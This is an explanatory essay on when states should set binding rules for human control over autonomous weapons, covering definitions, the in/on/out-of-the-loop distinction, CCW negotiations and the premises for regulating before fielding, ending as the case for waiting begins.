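# When to set binding human-control rules for autonomous weapons: before or after they are fielded

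## What counts as an autonomous weapon, human control and fielding

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", although existing ones look like guns, missiles and drones. Diplomats have argued about them in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly over human control, including what a person must know about an attack in advance and how far they must be able to limit it or call it off.

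Governments disagree about when to set binding rules on human control of autonomous weapons. Some want the rules in place before armed forces field the weapons, that is, before soldiers receive them for operational use. Others would rather wait, or see no need for new rules. The dispute is hard to follow because "autonomous", "control" and "deployment" each have several meanings. Depending on the definitions used, the same weapon may or may not count as autonomous, and the same rule may come before or after deployment.

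### A definition by function

Most definitions depend on what a weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. The United States defended this approach in a paper for the Geneva talks, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), arguing that the test is whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, however sophisticated its reasoning. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous without artificial intelligence, as the Turkish broadcaster A News points out. A remotely operated drone does not count, however advanced it is, as long as a person chooses the target and fires.

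In September 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that hosts the talks, agreed on a common description of autonomous weapons. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), it covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the record how delegations should read it, according to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript. He said a system counts if it is capable of these things, whatever its designers built it for. He also said that personnel have picked the target if they have determined the particular enemy formation to attack, but that the weapon is autonomous if they have only told it to look for tanks and it finds the individual tank.

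In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) examines what it means to "select" a target. In NATO practice, selection is a long filtering process. Politicians approve classes of target, analysts build up files on candidates, lawyers validate them, commanders rank them, and someone confirms the target's identity just before the attack. No weapon in service does all of this. An autonomous weapon does only the last part. It searches an area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, and attacks if they match, with the match serving as approval. People have still chosen the profile and the area. Sari concludes that a definition should be based on how the operator and the system divide the work. This seems right, since "without human intervention" is never true of the whole process.

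The same reasoning excludes decision-support software from the category. The American Project Maven, for instance, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Its output may influence who is killed, but the system does not fire weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time.

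The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for American legislators, classes "fire and forget" missiles as "human in the loop" because an operator has selected the target, even though nobody steers the missile afterwards. Weapons with a human on the loop fall inside the American definition of autonomous weapons because the weapon selects the target, even if an operator can veto the attack. The Congressional Research Service (2023) still distinguishes these supervised weapons, whose operators can monitor and halt an attack, from "human out of the loop" weapons, which select and engage targets without further intervention.

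The three positions are modes of use rather than kinds of machine. Imagine a gun turret with a radar, a computer and a console. In one setting, the computer proposes a target and the gun fires only if the operator presses a key. In another, the gun fires after five seconds unless the operator cancels. In a third, the gun fires without a countdown. The barrel, the radar and nearly all the code are the same in each setting. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, the political scientist Sauer (2016) identified the problem this creates for arms control: if full autonomy comes down to flipping a software switch, how can anyone tell whether a given system is operating autonomously at a given moment?

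A supervisor on the loop can lose the veto without anyone touching the switch, for example if jamming cuts the radio link. If an incoming missile leaves two seconds to react, the supervisor formally has a veto but little chance to use it.

Autonomy also varies from one function of a weapon to another. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves, detonates and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person does the targeting. They describe the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun as using motion detectors for targeting but having no autonomous trigger, navigation or movement. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on the function and the setting in question.

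### Four weapons put to the test

The first example is the anti-vehicle mine, which explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a vehicle, without anyone approving the blast. Read literally, the functional definition might well include it, but Sari excludes it because a typical mine reacts to a stimulus without applying criteria or comparing candidates. Delegations in Geneva have also treated mines as a matter for a separate CCW protocol, which states amended in 1996. Armies had already laid such mines for decades by then, so it is too late to set rules for them before fielding.

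The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill, all without operator input. Judged by function, it is autonomous, normally with a human on the loop. Sauer, however, calls it merely automatic, because it is fixed on a ship, fires at objects and repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits. According to Sari, the British government argued in 2018 that such a gun detects targets by the controller's parameters but does not select them by its own reasoning. Neither argument fits well with the chair's 2026 reading. A crew that switches on the gun has specified a class of targets, and the gun finds the individual missile. On that reading Phalanx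 is autonomous, and the chance to set rules before fielding it passed in 1980. The use of the same logic elsewhere remains open, since navies have so far pointed these guns at military objects in places with few civilians.

Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, is the clearest case of the four. A loitering munition flies over an area, finds a target and crashes into it. After its crew launches it into a predefined zone, Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks whatever matches, without further human confirmation. An ordinary anti-radiation missile uses similar technology to home in on radar emissions, but it is not autonomous when its crew fires it at one particular radar, because the crew has chosen the target.

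Harpy has already been fielded, but a rule could still precede the fielding of a similar weapon with a different target profile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the wording. The ban would not affect radar-hunting weapons like Harpy. It might still take effect before weapons that hunt people are fielded, though reports from several wars have put that in doubt.

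The last case is a drone with terminal guidance. A pilot watches the video feed, picks out a truck and locks on. Software then steers the drone through the final stretch, even if jamming has cut the link. The software improves the aim at a target the pilot has already chosen. The chair's draft of June 2026, which Sari quotes, expressly left out systems whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. So this drone is not autonomous, and it has a human in the loop.

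A homing weapon is very close to the border, however. Sari notes that it becomes something like Harpy if the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may attack any member of a class within a search area. A drone whose software could find and choose targets alone is also hard to classify when a pilot is choosing them. The capability test would include it, but the sentence about targets that personnel determine would exclude it. In den Bosch asked delegations to read the two together, which leaves room for argument about whether such a drone counts. The drone is also the most awkward case for timing, because the army may already have the airframe and guidance and lack only an update that lets the drone search for targets itself. A rule made now would come after the airframe and guidance were fielded but before the update was.

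### What "meaningful human control" demands

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs every weapon. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties fall on states and people, not on machines. Governments disagree about whether the duties are enough, or whether the law should also specify how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon.

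The British group Article 36 supplied the best-known formula, "meaningful human control", at the end of 2013. (The group shares its name with a treaty provision on weapons reviews, discussed below.) Sauer explains that an operator needs enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon and the ability to assess its effects; mindlessly pressing a button is not sufficient. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sauer objects that in some circumstances the appropriate level might be none. The American delegation had a decent reply, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends may control each step but exercise hardly any judgment. Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee meaningful control.

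A weapon could also meet a proposed standard of human control with nobody in the loop. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To secure it, under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's intervention, and make sure that it can shut down in time. None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike.

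Governments disagree about the legal force and meaning of such a phrase. The American delegation objected that it was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia maintained that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting in September 2026. Türkiye accepted the agreed text on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control at every phase of use.

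Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust one can place in a system's performance. Engineers and testers build up indirect control before fielding, while operators exercise direct control during an attack. In 2016 the ICRC asked whether extensive indirect control can make up for little direct control, and governments still have not agreed on an answer.

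Even within a single attack, lawyers dispute when the operator must finish verifying the target. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator should do this in full before launch. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and that with a weapon like Harpy nobody knows which object that is until the weapon has found it. If he is right, the operator cannot completely fulfil the duty before activating the weapon.

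### Stages of a weapon, and three times to regulate it

A weapon passes through research, development, testing and fielding before its first use in battle, and some weapons are later used widely. Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, names three times at which states can regulate a weapon, defined in a University of Oxford seminar notice. Regulation *ex ante* comes before anyone has used the weapon in battle, regulation *in media res* comes while the weapon is new and in limited use, and regulation *post facto* comes after wide use over a sustained period. The stages and the times for regulation match up as follows.

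| Stage | What happens | Timing of a rule made at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Laboratories and firms work on sensors, software and robotics, much of it civilian | Ex ante |
| Development | Engineers build a weapon for a military customer | Ex ante |
| Test | Makers and armed forces try it on ranges and in simulations | Ex ante |
| Fielding | Units receive it for operational use | Ex ante, until someone uses it in battle |
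| First use | A few forces use it in combat | In media res |
| Widespread use | Many forces use it for a sustained period | Post facto |

Renic treats a rule as ex ante if it comes before a weapon is used in battle, even if the weapon has already been fielded. If an army kept a new weapon in its depots for ten years without a war, a treaty in the tenth year would come after fielding but would still be ex ante. The order of the stages can also vary. When soldiers test prototypes on the enemy in wartime, the test is also the first use, and fielding comes afterwards. InfoCom cites reports that Russia and Ukraine are already testing fleets of autonomous drones in their war.

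"Before deployment" is even vaguer. It may mean before the weapon is first delivered to a unit, before it is sent to a theatre of war, or before an operator switches it on. Phalanx entered production in 1978 and service in 1980, so a treaty in 1979 would have preceded its fielding but come too late to stop its development or the start of its manufacture. Anyone who wants rules "before deployment" should therefore say which step the rules must precede.

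The verbs in a rule often determine which stages of a weapon's life it covers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sought to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons, which would cover nearly every stage. The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft mostly concerned use, though under one paragraph states were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing in the final week of talks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. A rule that governs only use can be set before a weapon is fielded and still leave every state free to build and stockpile it.

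Deveraux (2026) finds that American military guidance covers testing, experimentation and approval during development but lacks principles for using autonomous weapons afterwards.

Software makes fielding hard to date, because a gun's code may change every month after the gun reaches the fleet. The December 2025 draft called on states to review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. In effect, each such update has its own pre-fielding stage.

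### What makes a rule binding, and who makes it

A rule binds a state when the state has a legal duty to follow it. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as law, also binds states that never signed the relevant treaty. The duty to verify targets is one such customary rule. A political declaration is a promise that creates no legal duty. Governments can agree on one quickly and drop it without breaking the law. A national directive, such as US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, binds the armed forces of the government that issued it, and that government can rewrite it.

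In treaty language, "shall" imposes a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. In den Bosch explained that he had removed the manufacturing paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The remaining text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It uses "must" in several places, but Türkiye stated for the record that it reads these passages as only restating existing obligations.

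Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets one binding procedure that applies before fielding, the weapons review. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australia and Germany, for example, have written guidance for their reviewers. The review is limited as a tool of early regulation because each state judges its own weapon against existing law, so a review cannot supply a standard of human control that states have not yet agreed. The obligation also binds only parties to the Protocol. Türkiye, which is not a party, said it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

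New international rules would most likely come from the CCW, if its members can agree on them. The convention is a framework, and separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can block what all the others support. Its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the group's mandate, which requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. Consensus keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, but a text can go only as far and as fast as the most reluctant of them will accept. In November 2026 the parties extended the group's work through 2028 and left open whether the result will be binding.

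Many of the governments that want a binding protocol favour a two-tier approach, which Switzerland described in the September talks as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. In the ICRC's version, the first tier would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The second would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus used to carry both troops and schoolchildren would be off limits. The tiers need not take effect at the same stage, because a ban can stop a weapon while it is being designed, whereas a limit on targets, area or duration starts to matter only when someone plans an attack.

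## The case for binding rules before deployment

A ban can stop a weapon at the design stage only if states agree on it early enough. The public campaign for an early ban began with *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The two groups called for a treaty and national laws to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2012) said that such weapons did not yet exist, but that many experts expected them within 20 to 30 years and some expected them sooner. Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, wanted states to act before the weapons "show up in national arsenals".

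Most of the reasons the two groups gave concern what the weapons would do. They expected machines to fail at telling soldiers from civilians and at weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and courts to find nobody to punish afterwards. If they are right, a ban would be justified at any time. Showing that it has to come before fielding takes a separate argument about timing. Human Rights Watch and the clinic supplied much of that argument in a later report for the CCW's December 2016 review conference, in which they answered critics who called a ban premature. With additions from other writers, the argument has four premises.

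1. Control costs less before money, doctrine and careers depend on a weapon.
2. The first fielding sets off imitation and spread, including to armed groups.
3. If law waits, military practice sets the standard of acceptable control.
4. Harm from a mistaken delay cannot be undone, while states can amend a mistaken rule.

### Premise 1: control costs less early on

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time they do, the technology is so entangled with the economy and society that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call these two halves of the Collingridge dilemma the information problem and the power problem. Premise 1 applies the power problem to weapons.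 Advocates of waiting rely on the information problem, which counts against early rules.

If a navy buys a gun that fires without an operator's approval, giving it up in the first year would cost roughly the purchase price. Ten years later, the navy may have cut the crews who worked the old guns and rewritten its tactics around the new one. Officers may have built careers on running it, and a factory may depend on the maintenance contract. A ban would then cost far more, and many more people would lobby against it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic add that a government will be even more reluctant to give up a weapon if its competitors have it.

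The politics of the early talks fit the premise fairly well. Sauer observed in 2016 that no country had argued for developing or deploying autonomous weapons, and that only Israel and the United States had claimed benefits for them. Industry had little to lose either, since a company that sells robots to factories gains nothing from public talk of killer robots. Altmann and Sauer (2017) report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies urged the United Nations in August 2017 to step up its arms-control efforts.

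Altmann and Sauer quote a 2007 American defence roadmap whose ultimate goal for processor technology was a machine that could replace the operator, with equal or superior thinking speed. If plans and budgets form around a weapon years before anyone fields it, the period when control is easiest to establish may end well before fielding.

The main difficulty with premise 1 is that states have given up weapons after fielding them. To show that a ban could work, Human Rights Watch and the clinic themselves cite the treaties against poison gas, landmines and cluster munitions, which armies had owned and used for years. Sauer likewise wrote that arms control would remain possible even if technology overtook the talks. So the premise has to be that late control is worse than early control, not that it never happens, and it is worse partly because of the harm done in the meantime. For example, armed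 forces used cluster munitions widely in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, before states agreed the convention against them in 2008.

How hard it is to impose human control after deployment depends less on how many autonomous weapons a state has bought than on whether it has reorganised its forces around them. When the autonomy is in the software, it might be unusually easy to give up, because an army could keep its drones and restore the setting that requires an operator's approval. This works as long as the army still has the operators and the radio links. An army that has built its force around one supervisor for every hundred drones cannot go back to approving each strike by changing a setting.

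### Premise 2: the first fielding sets off imitation and spread

In a 2014 essay in Ethik und Militär, *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Goose explained how he expected these weapons to spread. Once one state acquires them, others may feel they have to follow to defend themselves. Countries that could not develop such a weapon from scratch can get hold of one and reverse-engineer it, which is easier. Repressive governments and armed groups with little regard for the law may then obtain them too.

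Altmann, a physicist who assesses new military technologies before they are deployed, and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread faster than nuclear weapons did. A nuclear programme needs sustained effort by a state, as well as ores and centrifuges that export controls can target. Autonomous weapons use parts that civilian firms already make, such as the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, which had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The autonomy itself is software, which anyone can copy and hackers can steal. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing armed drones could build a crude autonomous version, and they counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had also used armed drones by then, and a group willing to kill indiscriminately does not need military-grade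 precision.

A government that sincerely prefers restraint can still abandon it because it expects a rival to do so, and this pressure can start before anyone has fielded an autonomous weapon. In March 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines. He added that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would have to decide how best to compete.

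Altmann and Sauer propose preventive arms control, which means prohibiting a military application before anyone deploys it. The prohibition would cover a specific practice rather than AI or robotics as a whole, since civilians use both so widely that banning them would be futile. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers similarly left other military lasers alone. To decide whether a weapon should be prohibited, they use two tests from Cold War arms control. A weapon undermines arms-race stability if one side's deployment provokes a response that leads the first side to deploy more. It undermines crisis stability if it gives governments more reason to attack quickly in a crisis, before they can check what is happening.

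They argue that autonomous swarms fail both tests, and their reasoning about crises is more original. Suppose two hostile states deploy swarms of armed drones near each other during a political crisis. Each side's software must respond to signs of an attack within a split second or risk losing the swarm. One program mistakes sunlight glinting off a wing for a rocket flame. Its drones evade or fire, the other program reacts, and the two sides are fighting before any official has looked at a screen. Nobody could have rehearsed the encounter because the two swarms had never met.

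The evidence for this comes from other automated systems. In April 2011 the pricing algorithms of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse on the New York Stock Exchange, which continued until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, but people had ten to thirty minutes to double-check the warnings and did not launch. Altmann and Sauer point out that an exchange has an authority that can halt trading, but no comparable authority can stop two states in a crisis.

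These cases show that interacting algorithms can escalate out of control. They do not show how often armed swarms would do so, or whether engineers could build in a pause. Altmann and Sauer accept that the escalation mechanism would not operate where only one side has the weapons. But if the danger is real, it affects when rules should be set. In their account, once a clear military advantage seems close, each state speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the race is then likely to outpace any negotiation to prevent it.

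If autonomy needs only cheap parts and software that anyone can copy, critics can reply that a treaty cannot stop it from spreading, and that armed groups do not sign treaties anyway. Altmann and Sauer accept that verification would be hard when autonomy can depend on one software setting. No state would open its weapons software to inspectors, and a state that cheated could change the setting back within minutes of an inspection. They treat this ease of cheating as a reason to reject a moratorium, but it seems to count equally against a ban. They answer that a ban promises enough benefit for governments to put real resources into solving the verification problem.

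As a partial solution, they also propose that states fit their weapons with "glass boxes", sealed recorders that log the data passing between the weapon and its operators. A state accused of an illegal attack would hand over the encrypted record to an international monitoring body. The record would help establish whether a person had been in control, at least for states that had joined the treaty and fitted the recorders.

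It is also unclear how much of the spread the first fielding would cause. Other states adopted the Phalanx naval gun after the United States Navy fielded it, which shows that fielding can lead to imitation. But that took decades, and the gun does not search for targets ashore. Armed groups got their drones without an autonomous model to copy. A treaty among states would probably do little about crude homemade weapons that attack whatever their cameras pick out. It could do more about the reliable, well-tested versions that only a defence industry can build in quantity, and that armed groups and poorer states would otherwise buy, capture or receive as gifts.

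### Premise 3: if law waits, practice sets the standard

In the study of international relations, a norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. Scholars usually explain new norms as the result of public argument, in which campaigners persuade some governments, those governments persuade others, and a treaty may eventually follow. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms also emerge from practice. When armed forces develop, test, train with and use a weapon, they incidentally establish what counts as a normal way to use it.

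Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well within an organisation. Respect for human rights is a fundamental norm, while a rule that an air defence crew should let the computer fire when time is short would be a procedural one. Bode and Huelss think that procedures, usually seen as merely carrying out fundamental norms, can also shape them. A unit adopts a procedure because it is efficient, other units copy it, and after some years people take the routine for the right way of doing things. Little of this happens in public, so hardly anyone objects. By the time diplomats write a rule, a working standard already exists, and the proposed rule looks like an attack on normal practice.

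Advocates of setting rules before deployment use air defence as their main example for autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss conclude in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* that decades of using air defence systems with autonomous features have already shifted norms gradually, by setting standards for what counts as meaningful human control. The Patriot surface-to-air missile system, used by the German armed forces among others, can select and engage targets by itself. A paper for BAKS, the German government's academy for security policy, observes that such functional autonomy is not new, and that hardly anybody noticed it until recently.

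Such a standard takes hold as generals, allies and manufacturers get used to crews that only supervise the computer, and "human control" comes to include a veto with little time to use it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic, by contrast, insist that control is meaningful only if people exercise it over individual attacks. Applying that standard to every weapon now would require many armies to switch off equipment they depend on. Sauer, who wanted a comprehensive ban, already thought in 2016 that it might be reasonable to exempt defensive systems that target only incoming munitions. The exemption may well be sensible, but it also shows how existing practice shapes the rule.

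Bode and Huelss offer American drone strikes as a parallel. The strikes' legality under international law was unclear, and they were often justified on the grounds that the state where the target was hiding was "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. Repeated use made the strikes look ordinary and their further spread harder to challenge. In a shorter piece, Bode and Huelss (2017) recall that unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War undermined norms that states had agreed on beforehand. That example gives less support to early rules, because the rules came first and practice overrode them.

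Such practice is not law, as Bode and Huelss acknowledge, and the drone strikes fall well short of creating a customary rule. States can still agree on a treaty that contradicts what their armies do, but the armies with the most practice belong to the governments whose consent a treaty needs most. In a forum that decides by consensus, those governments can block any rule against what their armies already do.

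Another objection is that practice might produce good standards. Crews learn where a weapon fails, and commanders learn to keep it away from civilians. Practice can even turn people against a weapon. Bode and Huelss note that comprehensive regulation of chemical and nuclear weapons came only after armies had used them in the world wars. Premise 3 therefore supports a claim about who sets the standard and on what grounds. If nobody else intervenes, the people who run the weapon will set it, mostly on grounds of efficiency, and the civilians affected will have no say.

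The premise also poses a problem for anyone who wants to set the deadline at fielding. On Bode and Huelss's account, norms start to form during development, testing and training, so a rule made the day before fielding would already be late. A rule for air defence would now be decades late. The premise therefore now mainly supports rules for weapons whose routines are not yet established, such as those that would search for people.

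### Premise 4: mistaken delay is worse than a mistaken rule

Each premise so far gives a reason to think that delay has drawbacks. An early rule has drawbacks too, and premise 4 is meant to show that they are smaller. Goose made this case in a 2015 essay for Human Rights Watch, arguing that it would be irresponsible to "wait and see" because nobody could reverse the weapons' spread once states had developed them. He conceded that nobody can prove a technical fix impossible, but added that nobody can prove one possible either.

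When neither side has proof, Human Rights Watch and the clinic appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The two groups extend the principle to weapons. They see a threat of serious and irreversible harm to civilians, uncertainty about the technology, and a cost-effective remedy in a treaty. In his 2014 essay, Goose went further and read the principle as placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the weapon.

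A treaty's drawbacks may go beyond the effort of negotiating it. Some critics quoted in the 2016 report hope that autonomous weapons will make targeting more precise and so reduce the danger to civilians. If they are right, a ban would lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented, and precaution could then count against the ban. The asymmetry in premise 4 still holds, since states can repeal a rule more easily than they can recall a weapon, but deaths caused by a mistaken ban are as irreversible as deaths caused by mistakenly allowing the weapons.

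Human Rights Watch and the clinic give a good partial answer: weapons with a human in the loop offer many of the same benefits. They can be just as precise, and operating them remotely keeps soldiers just as safe. A ban would rule out speed beyond human reaction and the ability to fight without a radio link, but the two groups consider both dangerous in themselves. Sauer (2021) similarly concludes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. An army whose drones lose their radio link to jamming every day would value those benefits more highly.

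A rough calculation shows how much turns on such judgements. The numbers below are an illustration. They are invented, and only their proportions matter.

Suppose a new autonomous weapon will prove either harmful or useful on balance, and nobody knows which. If it is harmful and states wait, it does 4 units of harm a year for ten years, until a late rule takes effect. It does another 50 units that no late rule can prevent, because copies have reached people who ignore the law, for a total of 90. If the weapon is useful and states ban it early, they lose 2 units of benefit a year for five years, until they amend the rule, for a total of 10. Assume for now that an early rule prevents all the harm from a harmful weapon, and that waiting loses no benefit if the weapon is useful.

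If *p* is the probability that the weapon is harmful, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 10 from an early rule and *p* × 90 from waiting.

| Probability that the weapon is harmful | Expected cost of an early rule | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 1.8 | Waiting |
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.0 | Neither |
| 25% | 7.5 | 22.5 | Early rule |
| 50% | 5.0 | 45.0 | Early rule |

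The two choices break even when *p* equals *E* / (*E* + *L*), where *E* is the loss from a mistaken early rule and *L* is the harm that an early rule would have prevented. Here that is 10 / 100, or 10 per cent. On these numbers, states should act early even if they think the weapon will probably turn out well. This is the strongest form of premise 4, and it depends heavily on the assumptions that states correct a bad rule within five years and that a late rule leaves most of the damage in place.

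The CCW's record gives some reason to doubt that states would correct a rule so quickly. States adopted its protocol on mines in 1980 and did not amend it until 1996. That amendment tightened the rules, so it doesn't show how readily states would loosen one. Consensus protects bad rules as well as good ones, since a state that benefits from its rivals' restraint can object to lifting it. A party can leave a CCW protocol on a year's notice, though not in the middle of a war. Each row of the next table changes one assumption, except the last, which changes two.

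| Changed assumption | Cost of a mistaken rule (*E*) | Harm an early rule prevents (*L*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| States take 16 years to amend the rule | 32 | 90 | 26% |
| A useful weapon is worth 18 units a year, because it spares many civilians | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| A late rule arrives after three years and leaves no lasting damage | 10 | 12 | 45% |
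| Cheating and non-members let through nine-tenths of the harm | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Amendment takes 16 years, and a late rule works after three | 32 | 12 | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of harm at 60 per cent would still prefer an early rule after any single change in the table and would reject it only in the last row, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent would reject it after any one of the changes. People who agree on every premise except the chance of harm can therefore reasonably disagree about timing.

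If careful states obey an early rule and their rivals do not, the rule can be worse than waiting, however likely the weapon is to be harmful. Suppose that the rule prevents only 9 units of harm because rivals ignore it, and that it puts the careful states at a military disadvantage worth 10 units. Fear of this outcome is behind Work's remark about competitors, and the only remedy is a rule that the main rivals accept together.

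The arithmetic also leaves out that a ban on development stops people from gathering the evidence they would need to show that the ban was a mistake and amend it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic would have limited this problem by banning only research aimed at technology that is exclusively or explicitly for fully autonomous weapons, leaving civilian robotics and semi-autonomous weapons alone. Researchers in those fields could still learn whether machines can reliably recognise a tank, but they would learn much less about whether a machine can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

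The comparison means little to people who think it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill. No test result could make the weapon acceptable to them, which amounts to setting *p* at 100 per cent, so they have nothing to learn by waiting. The moral objection is therefore a reason to act early as well as to impose a ban, but only for people who already accept it.

### What follows if only some premises hold

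Premises 1 to 3 are reasons why *L*, the harm that an early rule would prevent, might be large. If entrenched interests delay a late rule, harm accumulates for years. If the weapon spreads after it is first fielded, some of the damage becomes permanent. If practice has already set the standard, a late rule is likely to be weaker than an early one. Premise 4 compares *L* with the harm a mistaken early rule would do. The argument therefore needs premise 4 and at least one of the first three, and one of those is enough if it is strong.

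If premise 2 fails because the weapons would spread through civilian technology regardless, an early treaty gives little protection against armed groups. It can still stop armies from reorganising around weapons that nobody controls, and set the standard of control before practices become routine. If only premise 2 holds, the states that matter are the few that might field the weapon first, and an agreement among them would achieve most of what a universal treaty would.

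Premise 3 alone shows only that staying silent has consequences, because armies go on setting standards while diplomats talk. Governments could respond without a treaty, by publishing national standards or by objecting openly when others use a weapon in ways they consider unacceptable. Without premise 4, premises 1 to 3 establish at most that delay does harm, which a defender of waiting can accept.

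The strength of evidence needed to justify an early rule also depends on how broad the rule is. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued in 2016 for an absolute ban because they expected limits to fail. Defenders of cluster munitions had once said that armies could lawfully use them on military targets in empty deserts, but armies went on to use them in towns. They thought states that owned autonomous weapons would be tempted in the same way. A total ban also gives up every useful application, so it sacrifices the most if it turns out to be a mistake. Human Rights Watch has since proposed prohibiting only systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulating the rest. A mistaken prohibition on weapons that target people would still leave armies free to shoot down missiles or hunt radars. That makes *E* smaller, so weaker evidence can justify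 adopting this part of the rule early.

The argument no longer fully applies to weapons already in service. States that own Phalanx or Harpy have paid for them and trained people to use them, and other states have seen what they can do, so premises 1 and 2 now help explain why these weapons would be hard to ban. The argument can still apply to further changes, such as a new target profile for a loitering munition or a software update that would let a drone look for its own targets.

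## The case for waiting

Nobody knows how a drone that looks for its own targets would perform in a town, and opponents of an early treaty see this as a reason to delay binding rules. In 2020 France, India, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called any move towards a new treaty "premature", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2020). Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a US State Department spokesman as saying it was "not the right time" to start negotiating one.

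American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made the fullest academic case against a ban. But in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they also called it shortsighted to put off legal and ethical questions until a working weapon exists. They wanted governments to start developing standards at once, without a treaty. The case for waiting is therefore a case for putting off binding international rules, and it has four premises.

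1. Nobody yet knows what the weapons will do, so early rules will cover too much or too little.
2. Autonomy may spare civilians, so a ban could cost lives.
3. Existing humanitarian law and weapons reviews already govern the weapons.
4. States that obey a rule will lose out to states that cheat, because nobody can verify compliance when autonomy is software.

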